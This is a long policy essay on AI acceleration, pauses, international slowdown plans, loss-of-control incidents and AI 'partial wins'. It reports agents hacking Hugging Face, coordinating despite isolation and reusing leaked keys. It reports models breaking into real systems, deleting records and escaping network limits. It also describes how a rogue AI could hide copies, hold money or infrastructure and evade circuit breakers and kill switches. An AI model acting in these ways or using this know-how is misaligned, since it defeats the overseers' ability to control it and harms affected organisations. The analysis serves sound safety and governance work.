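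Past leads in weapons have not always brought control. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe. But the United States held back partly by choice, and a misaligned AI might not. According to Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, American air power failed even with help from AI in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* attributes the failure to obsolete American forces and predicts that AI will favour major powers. On either account, better AI was not enough for the United States to win with its existing forces.

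Rivals could also shorten a lead by copying the leader's models. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries can extract the logic of the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems are built, without breaking into those systems. Copying a public model would still leave rivals behind the leader's internal models, but stealing an internal model would erase the lead at once. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* says it is impossible to protect a widely deployed model from a determined state, but that there is at least some chance of protecting one that never leaves the company.

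Christiano considers model theft one of the main dangers. Theft would prevent any one country from gaining a decisive advantage, but if the stolen model was misaligned, two countries would be running it. Neither could easily pause to fix it, because each would expect the other to keep running it.

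## Preparing for a fast takeover

A new law can easily take eighteen months to pass. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, that would be enough time for fifteen years of progress at today's rate. By the time the law passed, the newest systems would be as far ahead of the ones it was written for as today's models are ahead of the software of 2011.

Starting on legislation early helps. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, fully automated research takes about 17 months to reach the tenfold pace. A bill introduced on the day the acceleration began would pass just after research reached that pace, by which time AI would have made a little over three years' worth of progress.

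Legislatures can also act quickly. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But if AI advanced at ten times today's pace, six weeks would still bring more than a year's worth of progress at the current rate. A law written that fast may also give officials powers that nobody has thought through.

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and put those preparations into effect as evidence arrives. Governments can't delay decisions that need a new legal power, equipment that takes years to install, or someone else's consent. Officials can decide later which research jobs to stop and for how long. The conditions in the table are only examples.

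| Settle in advance | Who has to act | Condition that could activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to pause particular research jobs | Legislature | Auditors confirm that AI progress has passed an agreed pace |
| Permission for rival companies to slow down together | Legislature and competition authorities | A company reports a serious loss of control |
| Monitoring equipment in data centres | Governments, chip makers and data-centre owners | Two governments agree to limit AI training |
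| Stocks of masks and air filters | Health agencies | Laboratories detect an unknown infection |

Writing the conditions precisely is hard. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with the method, so a rule that paused research whenever progress doubled would have applied under some methods but not others. Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. A law could require two separate signs, such as faster progress and a jump in the share of research that AI does alone. That would reduce false alarms but might delay the response.

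### Seeing inside the companies

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to pace and constrain it, and prepare society to adapt. Finding out comes first because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so research could speed up sharply without outsiders noticing. Current reporting laws either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify which figures companies must report.

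A legislature could require each AI company to send a standard report to officials and independent auditors every three months. The report might give the share of research contributions that came from AI and the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. A sudden change in either could mean an explosion had begun. Figures on the company's research spending would help economists estimate r. The company would also have to explain who decides when AI may take over more of the research, and list any incidents involving its internal systems.

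Because a company could leave out awkward facts, Chan and colleagues also suggest that outsiders test models before the company uses them internally, or that they work inside the company as auditors or supervisors. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

OpenAI has begun a voluntary version. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations will get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.)

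Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that a six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers. OpenAI can't ask the team to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask for the removal of confidential evidence behind the finding, which limits what the public will learn. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. The evaluators have agreements to investigate and publish, but they can't order a shutdown, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can at a nuclear plant.

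### Setting the pace of automated research

A government that saw an explosion starting would need a way to slow it. Chan and colleagues suggest conditions for continuing, such as adequate monitoring or a limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Under such a limit, a regulator might let a company use a new model for research only if it was no more than modestly better than the last one and had passed a month of tests. People would then meet new problems in systems only slightly stronger than the ones they understood. The tests are the weak point because a company would benefit from making its model look less capable, and so might a misaligned model.

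Data-centre operators would also need a plan. A large data centre may run thousands of jobs for different customers, and an unprepared operator might have to choose between shutting down the whole building and doing nothing. Chan and colleagues propose preparing procedures for pausing particular research jobs. They also suggest running some tests on networks with no outside connection, so that a model can't escape and is hard to steal.

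Governments could also influence what the automated researchers work on. They might reserve computing power for alignment research, offer prizes, or promise to buy a treatment for a neglected disease if anyone develops one. These measures need less coercion than a pause, but they wouldn't stop a company from pursuing other work as fast as it can.

The danger between countries is that one government attacks another because it fears what the other's AI will soon be able to do. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents, running war games, and clarifying beforehand whether and how a country would try to deter a rival's scale-up. They also recommend funding research into verifying international agreements. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the government's AI standards centre and industry build a fully verifiable data centre together, while intelligence agencies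 develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its cooperation.

### Preparing to adapt

The remaining priority is to help institutions respond faster. A labour ministry could prepare a plan to pay people if several million lost their jobs within months, and a defence ministry could rehearse a crisis in which nobody knew whether an attack came from a foreign state or an AI. Chan and colleagues also recommend using AI in policy work so that governments can keep up. Governments would need to do this carefully, because a misaligned system that drafted the emergency orders would be well placed to weaken them.

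An explosion might also give whoever runs the government's AI too much power. A parliament could insist on tools good enough to check the executive's work, and civil society groups could get early access to systems that help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring the government's AI systems to follow the law. These safeguards can take years to establish, so a country that waited for the systems to arrive would start too late.

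### Pausing in practice

OpenAI's experience gives some evidence of whether a leading company can stop when it wants to. On August 18, 2026, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed down because its agents had hacked Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems, and its largest planned run remained on hold.

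OpenAI reported that stopping caused significant costs and delays, and some work had to wait until engineers moved it to safer systems. The company also extended its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

A month later, on September 20, a research model in training still reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system caught this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*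 reports that this was the second pause in three months and that the models had no internet connection when training resumed.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company introduced in November. Each research job gets an identification number. Before a model produces output for that job, the software running the model requests permission from the system. Once somebody has stopped the job, the system denies permission, so the model produces no more output for it even if the rest of the job's code keeps running. If the system fails, it denies every request.

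OpenAI puts the maximum delay at 35 seconds, counted from when Control Room receives the order to stop. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps took their full time, the model could continue for an hour before the 35 seconds began. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job. A model copied to somebody else's computers could also run without Control Room's permission.

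Research jobs that use AI agents also need an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For a training run, it might have to show that the model can't reach the internet and that monitors would detect any attempt. Aviation and nuclear power use the same method, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls matching the quality of their safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. Even so, the requirement shifts the burden of proof from whoever wants to stop the work to the researchers who want to continue it.

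### What a pause leaves to rivals

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A company with a three-month lead would lose more than a quarter of it if it stopped all progress for that long while its rivals kept going. The pauses set OpenAI back less than that because other work continued. But if progress were ten times faster, 25 days would equal about eight months of progress at today's pace, and a company would find it much harder to decide to pause.

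A voluntary pause doesn't bind competitors, as PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* illustrates. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a pause with other leading companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement may be difficult. Even willing companies would need to know that the others had stopped. Electricity use shows that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

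OpenAI does not think voluntary pauses are enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory national rules and shared international standards on when development should slow or stop. A company that already pays for safeguards has an obvious interest in making its rivals pay too, but requiring the same of rivals is also the only way for it to be cautious without falling behind. National rules could solve this problem among American companies, but they would not bind a company in China.

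### The AI 2040 plan

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for slowing AI development internationally. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, describes in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten how the deal would work.

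By the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI systems has convinced the American government that events are getting out of control, but it fears that slowing down alone would put China ahead. China has similar worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which few companies can design and few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for the giant power supplies that large data centres need. Then they move the chips to licensed sites that each side can inspect.

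Companies keep training AI at these sites, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and put them to work on alignment. People wait until they are confident that AI systems are fully aligned, around 2040, before giving them the final say over things such as nuclear weapons. Elected and unelected human leaders still make everyday policy.

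The plan avoids a longer delay because the deal might not hold. The Iran nuclear agreement lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also let people train dangerous systems on ever fewer machines, which inspectors would struggle to find.

Some of the verification is possible now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

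Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because neither country wants to reveal its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, data centres would contain monitoring hardware, and a separate facility trusted by both sides would be used for confidential checks. Inspectors could, for instance, rerun a random sample of recorded jobs there and see whether the results matched. If 1% of the jobs broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. This sampling would miss any jobs the data centre didn't record.

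To discourage cheating, the plan gives each country the power to disable the other's chips, an arrangement that Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China detected cheating, it could stop sending them.

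### Hidden chips, emergency powers and lost time

Alexander reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, so the plan has to allow for a secret project using the other 1.5%. That project would need 67 years to do the research that all existing chips could do in one year if research speed rose in proportion to computing power, or about eight years if it rose only with the square root. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That may be right, but it depends on how much the project needs large experiments, which nobody has measured well, and on how many ideas it could copy from the open sites.

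Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the deal could work without trust. Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. He also cites the project's own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet and some of the core work has not started. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would watch and threaten each other but gives almost no procedure for making decisions together. If American officials thought a new model was safe and Chinese officials disagreed, even a perfect record of its training would not settle whether to raise the limit.

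The deal could make a later explosion worse. Computing power would pile up during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed, somebody could use all of it at once. Forethought thinks this matters little if an explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly have killed everyone. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan might create the danger it was meant to avoid. The case for Plan A therefore depends partly on whether software alone can drive an explosion, which is still unsettled.

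Emergency powers are also open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander defends the plan's chip rules as ordinary regulation, under which factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, much as food producers do. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog sees the rules as real-time monitoring of all computing power by the American and Chinese governments. Alexander's comparison seems fair while the rules cover only huge data centres. It weakens if dangerous training moves to smaller machines, because officials would then have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses.

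A law can limit the abuse of emergency powers without slowing the first response. It could let a regulator stop a computing job immediately, but require a court to review the order within a week and have the order expire after three months unless the legislature renews it. It could apply the same threshold to every company and require the regulator to publish its reasons for each order. None of this would help much if the government ignored its courts.

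Delaying advanced AI would mean more deaths as well as lost profits. As a rough illustration, suppose advanced AI could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by nearly 4 points. Someone who puts the risk at 30% might easily accept a ten-year delay, but someone who puts it at 1% could not, because the delay could cut the risk by at most 1 point.

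Alexander answers that progress would still be fast under the slowdown, with a cure for cancer by 2035 and enormous economic growth. Those benefits depend on the plan's limited AI systems being both extremely capable and safely contained. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that if progress was going to be modest anyway, slowing it would delay useful inventions without any benefit.

### Defences that could deny an easy victory

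Defences are useful even if no government manages to slow AI down. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attacker's abilities grow enormously in the story while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that better cyber, biological and information defences could make an AI victory far from certain, though he still favoured slowing AI down.

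His argument is strongest for software. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws, and Chan and colleagues agree that attack and defence could both move at AI speed in cyberspace. But people still have to install the repairs, and a hospital with old equipment may take months. Lehane cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman on a "defenders window", a limited time in which defenders can use the strongest AI before powerful hacking tools become widespread.

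Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps can help. If each infected person would normally infect three others, preventing three quarters of infections lowers that number to 0.75, and the outbreak shrinks. These measures would not be a complete defense, since an AI could release several pathogens at once or look for one that spreads in another way. But a country can install them years before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

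Buterin wants people to have their own AI assistants that warn them about manipulation. Such an assistant would help against a stranger's lies, but it would do nothing if it was working with the liar.

Misaligned AIs could weaken all of these defences. If they write the security updates, watch the laboratories and advise the public, they can leave gaps for an attacker or stop working at the crucial moment. Using AIs from rival developers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face also found a way to cooperate. People might also be unable to tell which of two very capable systems was lying about the other.

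The objection is much weaker against defences that don't need a trustworthy AI to operate them. A stored mask or a hand-operated valve in a water plant works even if no AI can be trusted. Some software can come with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A small, simple program can check that proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it, though people still have to make sure the specification is right. Buterin's case is therefore more convincing for equipment that people install and test beforehand than for a defence in which one AI fights another.

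These measures can deter a takeover attempt without making success impossible. Suppose again that an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 40%. If better defences lowered that chance from 50% to 30%, the AI would do better to keep cooperating. But an AI that expected developers to retrain or replace it soon might see little value in cooperating and attack at much worse odds.

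## Partial wins in which AI seizes something but not everything

Defences that stop an AI from taking everything may still let it take something. An AI that could not defeat an army might still hold a data centre, a fortune or a port's control system, and people might be unable to take it back or unwilling to accept the losses from trying. How serious this is depends on how much harm the AI does and how hard it is to stop.

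### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues sort cases of loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway without standing the fallen ones back up, so persistence doesn't include the work of rebuilding.

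They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain, as when a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs and it bought a dozen for $31 without permission. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

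Economic damage sets the lower and upper boundaries of a partial win. The lower one comes from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion today. The upper one is an existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no accepted figure for the damage this would cause, so they put it at roughly $550 trillion for illustration.

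| Degree | Estimated damage | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded | Between the two thresholds | 8 |
| Strict | About $550 trillion | 4 |

They turn damage into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion).

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62 and damage of $624 billion scores 80, so those 18 points represent about 450 times as much damage.

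A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, but only these 12 had enough detail for Stix and colleagues to estimate the damage. The eight bounded scenarios include two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics and a war. All four strict scenarios end in extinction. Even the mildest of the 12 costs about $30 billion, some 20 times the lower threshold. These counts reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how likely each outcome is.

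One of the eight bounded scenarios shows why that degree is the closest match for a partial win. An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. If people gave up on removing it, the result would be a partial win.

The match is imperfect because Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so a more severe event is always more persistent in their graph. But an AI could quietly keep $50 million for decades, a mild loss that nobody could reverse. The damage is low enough to class this as a deviation, although deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. The review probably missed many such scenarios, since it is hard to estimate the damage from an AI that is mostly hiding.

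*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from a different distinction, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. A partial win could last for either reason. Governments can do more about the costly cases, because they can lower the cost in advance.

### What an AI could hold without ruling

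Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It could survive in one region with only some of these. People still build, supply and repair most of this infrastructure, so an AI that held only part of the world would usually depend on people elsewhere.

| What the AI holds | What it needs to last | What people could cut off |
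|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Electricity, cooling and replacement chips | The power supply, network links and chip deliveries |
| Money | Accounts or digital wallets, and people willing to trade | Bank accounts and currency exchanges |
| A company | Legal registration, customers and people to sign for it | Licences, contracts and the directors' authority |
| An infrastructure network | Working equipment, repair crews and continued access | Remote control, if staff can run the equipment by hand |
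| A population of copies | Machines to run on and a way to replace lost copies | Known machines, stolen passwords and the flaws that let it spread |

A large data centre is valuable but hard to hide, because it uses a lot of electricity and needs constant repairs. An AI could keep one for years only if the people maintaining it cooperated or did not know who was in control.

An AI with money could rent computers and hire workers who didn't know an AI employed them. A bank can freeze an account within minutes, but a digital wallet is harder to freeze. Cutting off an AI's money might also only slow it down. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a model looked for money to buy something it needed, failed, and found a free substitute.

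An AI could control an entirely legal company through a human director who signed whatever the AI drafted. A court could dissolve the company, but officials would first have to discover that the director was not in charge. If the company made a useful medicine, patients might campaign to keep it open.

An AI that controlled an infrastructure network would have the most leverage, since people could not cut it off without losing the service themselves. If it ran a city's water pumps, for example, the city might have to tolerate it until engineers had installed separate controls. The AI would still need those engineers whenever a pump broke, so both sides would have a reason to avoid a fight.

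Copies of an AI are the hardest thing to remove, but they give it little power by themselves. A dormant copy needs only storage space, and Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave such copies on scattered devices and restart them once people relaxed. However, a copy has to run to accomplish anything, and running the strongest models takes many expensive chips.

An AI has to choose between power and concealment unless it can combine several holdings. For example, hidden copies might run a company and use its profits to rent computers for more copies. The copies would still be there if people closed the company, and if people deleted the copies, a company director might be left who could restart them from a backup. People would have to find the connections between the holdings and cut them at about the same time.

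### How long the 2026 incidents lasted

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 controlled computers and held passwords that nobody had meant to give them, but only for days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a group of 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on July 11.

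Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that something external ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out only the remaining agents, on July 13, so the larger part of the attack may have stopped by accident.

An earlier clean-up had not lasted. On July 6, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the software they had been using to communicate, which erased all their messages. It restarted its tests the next day, and within about 24 hours new agents had set up another message board. The new agents had the same training and similar tasks, so they found the same opportunity again without needing a copy to survive the clean-up.

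80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that agents in a separate test later found keys the first group had left behind and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. This set off OpenAI's alarm on July 19 and led the company to discover the earlier attack. METR's investigation did not cover this second intrusion. These events show that agents can benefit from what earlier agents took, but Cotra's inference that a hidden group could last inside an AI company goes well beyond that.

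Anthropic's four cases were smaller. The company disclosed three on July 30 after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. In each case, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Together, the cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

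Each run involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no coordination or concealment. One model stopped when it identified the systems as real, while another deleted a real company's records. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later judged the behaviour misaligned. It concluded that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased towards carrying on. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case, which is not one of these four.

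All of these incidents were temporary, and nobody has reported damage close to $1.4 billion, so they count as deviations. That label fits the damage, but it groups an attack by 700 agents, which required an emergency response from Hugging Face's security team, with an incident involving an unwanted box of eggs. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January but came to light only in August, so a model trying to keep a foothold would have had about seven months before anyone looked. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations could be early signs of something worse.

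### Who would respond

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND Europe, 2025) examines how developers and governments could prepare for such an emergency.

One proposal is for governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers and researchers would improve the tests, while governments would share information and track computing resources. When it was made, there was no consensus on which capabilities or warning signs mattered most. Detection relied heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, although a model may behave differently when it is being tested. People can also modify and run open models without the developer monitoring them. The Hugging Face attack suggests that developers should not be the only ones watching, since Hugging Face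 reported the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

Detecting an attack does not reveal who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a massive cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. For instance, a counterattack on China would not stop a rogue AI and could end any chance of a joint shutdown. Many also thought that most of the analysts who could quickly identify an AI attacker worked at private companies.

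The next step is escalation, which means deciding when an incident becomes an emergency and who must act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for escalation. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. California has since required large developers to report certain incidents, including loss of control.

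*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) offers one possible threshold. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could kill dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage, which matches the top level of China's disaster-relief plan. But an AI might do little harm while it establishes itself, so a threshold based on damage could be reached too late. A government could add a second threshold based on persistence, which would be met if, for example, a developer had been unable to stop a copy of its AI for 24 hours.

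Containment is mainly the developers' job at first. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare fast, flexible measures and governments to make AI models harder to steal. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. Containment may also fail if the AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

Responsibility for recovery is less clear, because Somani and colleagues' recommendations focus on the earlier stages, though power companies, hospitals and banks would do much of the rebuilding. Gruetzemacher says that responders should remove the threat before they lift containment, since otherwise they return to the conditions that allowed the incident. OpenAI's clean-up on July 6 is a small example. Gruetzemacher would not consider a fast recovery enough if the government stopped functioning or people lost the ability to choose their future.

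### The cost of removing an AI

The most reliable ways to stop a rogue AI would also disrupt things people need. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. The mildest are isolating particular systems and using automatic off switches. The next class involves shutting down networks and denying an AI computing power. The most drastic involves shutting down electricity and production, which means accepting catastrophic damage to avoid extinction. Even the loss of digital systems alone could interrupt deliveries of food and medicine.

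*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme measures that a country could in principle take alone and at short notice. It could set off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI against the rogue system. A pulse strong enough to damage the rogue AI's machines could also damage those in hospitals. An internet shutdown would stop many payments, and the AI would keep running on any machines that did not need a connection. A specialised AI would cause less disruption, but it would need people's trust and access to a great many computers.

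Suppose a rogue AI controls part of a regional power grid and does little harm. Shutting the grid down to remove it would cost $2 billion. If officials wait, there is a 10% chance that the AI will spread through the national grid, where removing it would cost $50 billion. Waiting then has an expected cost of $5 billion, so they should shut the regional grid down now. If the chance of spread is only 1%, waiting has an expected cost of $0.5 billion and looks like the better choice. A partial win could begin with a series of decisions to wait, each reasonable at the time, while the AI became more expensive to remove.

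If backup generators and manual controls reduced the cost of the shutdown to $200 million, acting would be cheaper than waiting even at a 1% chance. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. Priorities for preparation include food, medicine and spare power equipment, and supplies kept at home would also help. An AI that expected a quick shutdown would also have less reason to seize something.

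The right response also depends on whether the AI is deliberately resisting. If AI trading programs push one another into a crash without any of them trying to escape, an automatic halt can break the loop, as it does on stock exchanges. Operators can install these circuit breakers in advance with fairly little political difficulty. But an AI that is resisting may learn how the breaker works and avoid triggering it, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of stronger measures, with people authorising each step.

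### When a shutdown leaves a survivor

In a scenario exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington, even an international shutdown seemed to come too late. According to one participant, the AI went rogue so obviously that people had the best warning they could have hoped for. They unplugged servers around the world but took a few months to lock everything down. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most participants thought they had lost, because the AI would probably find a way to rebuild its power.

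If they were right, a partial win could be a stage on the way to a full takeover. But one exercise cannot show how likely that is. The organisers' assumptions determined what the AI could do, and the participants predicted its eventual victory instead of playing it out. A different group might have acted faster or chosen other targets. An exercise can reveal gaps in a plan, and this one revealed two. The shutdown was slow, and it also switched off the AI systems that might have helped to find the survivor.

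Many participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible. This adds only limited support, because the agents in that scenario had already spread through the world's digital infrastructure when the players learned what they were. Both exercises are better evidence about late containment than about containment in general.

Timing matters so much because finding every copy gets harder as the number of copies grows. If searchers have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, they will find all of 10 copies about 90% of the time, all of 100 copies 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 almost never. Real searches might do better because the copies could share a hiding method, so finding one would help searchers find the rest.

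But people may not have to find every copy. Suppose 1,000 copies would double in number every month if left alone, but searchers remove 60% of the copies at the end of each month. After a year, about 70 remain. If the searchers remove only 40% a month, the number grows to about 8,900. Only a removal rate of exactly 50% would keep it steady, so a partial win that depends on copying faster than searchers can remove copies will tend to shrink or grow.

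A partial win would last only if something held it in place. The AI might run out of computers it could use without being noticed, or the two sides might agree to divide control. People might also stop searching once the remaining copies seemed harmless. The Conficker computer worm infected millions of machines starting in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of them years later, partly because it did so little that owners had no urgent reason to remove it. Unlike the worm, an AI might wait for a better opportunity and change its plans.

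The best argument for containment is that an AI can survive without being powerful. Even a brilliant AI on a few computers can think only as much as those computers allow, and it needs other people's machines, money or labour to do more. The AI Futures Project's estimate for a hidden project supports this argument. But the AI in the exercise was already superintelligent, so it would not need an intelligence explosion and might need only one persuadable person with access to a data centre.

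Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits instead of trying to outsmart such a system. For example, a robot could refuse to start without a coded authorisation that its hardware checks, and a power plant could have a shutdown control that works only by hand. An AI might still persuade someone to help, but it would then have to persuade more people, and each attempt would give someone a chance to report it.

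## Partial wins by bargain, where AIs and humans divide control

People and AIs might also divide control by agreement. If neither side could remove the other without heavy losses, both might accept part of what they wanted. For example, AIs might run some data centres and factories for their own purposes and leave the rest of the world to people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines what could make such a settlement fail. He considers AIs whose goals conflict with people's and whose combined power is close to that of a state. They could fight without a government of their own, for instance by starting a civil war inside a human country.

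Goldstein starts from a bargaining model by the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that because fighting destroys things both sides value, there should always be a peaceful division that rational enemies both prefer to war. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from agreeing on that division or from trusting each other to respect it.

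### Why some division beats war

Suppose humans and AIs dispute resources worth 100 units. The winner of a war takes all 100, but each side loses 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. If the AIs have a 20% chance of winning, war is worth an average of 20 − 10 = 10 units to them and 80 − 10 = 70 to humans. Both sides therefore do better with any deal that gives the AIs between 10 and 30 units and leaves humans the rest than with war.

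The result assumes that neither side seeks risk and that they can split what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks few issues are impossible to split, because the side that gives way can receive a payment or a concession on another issue.

Now let the AIs' chance of winning rise to 80%.

| AIs' chance of winning | Value of war to AIs | Value of war to humans | AI shares that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
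| 20% | 10 | 70 | 10 to 30 |
| 80% | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |

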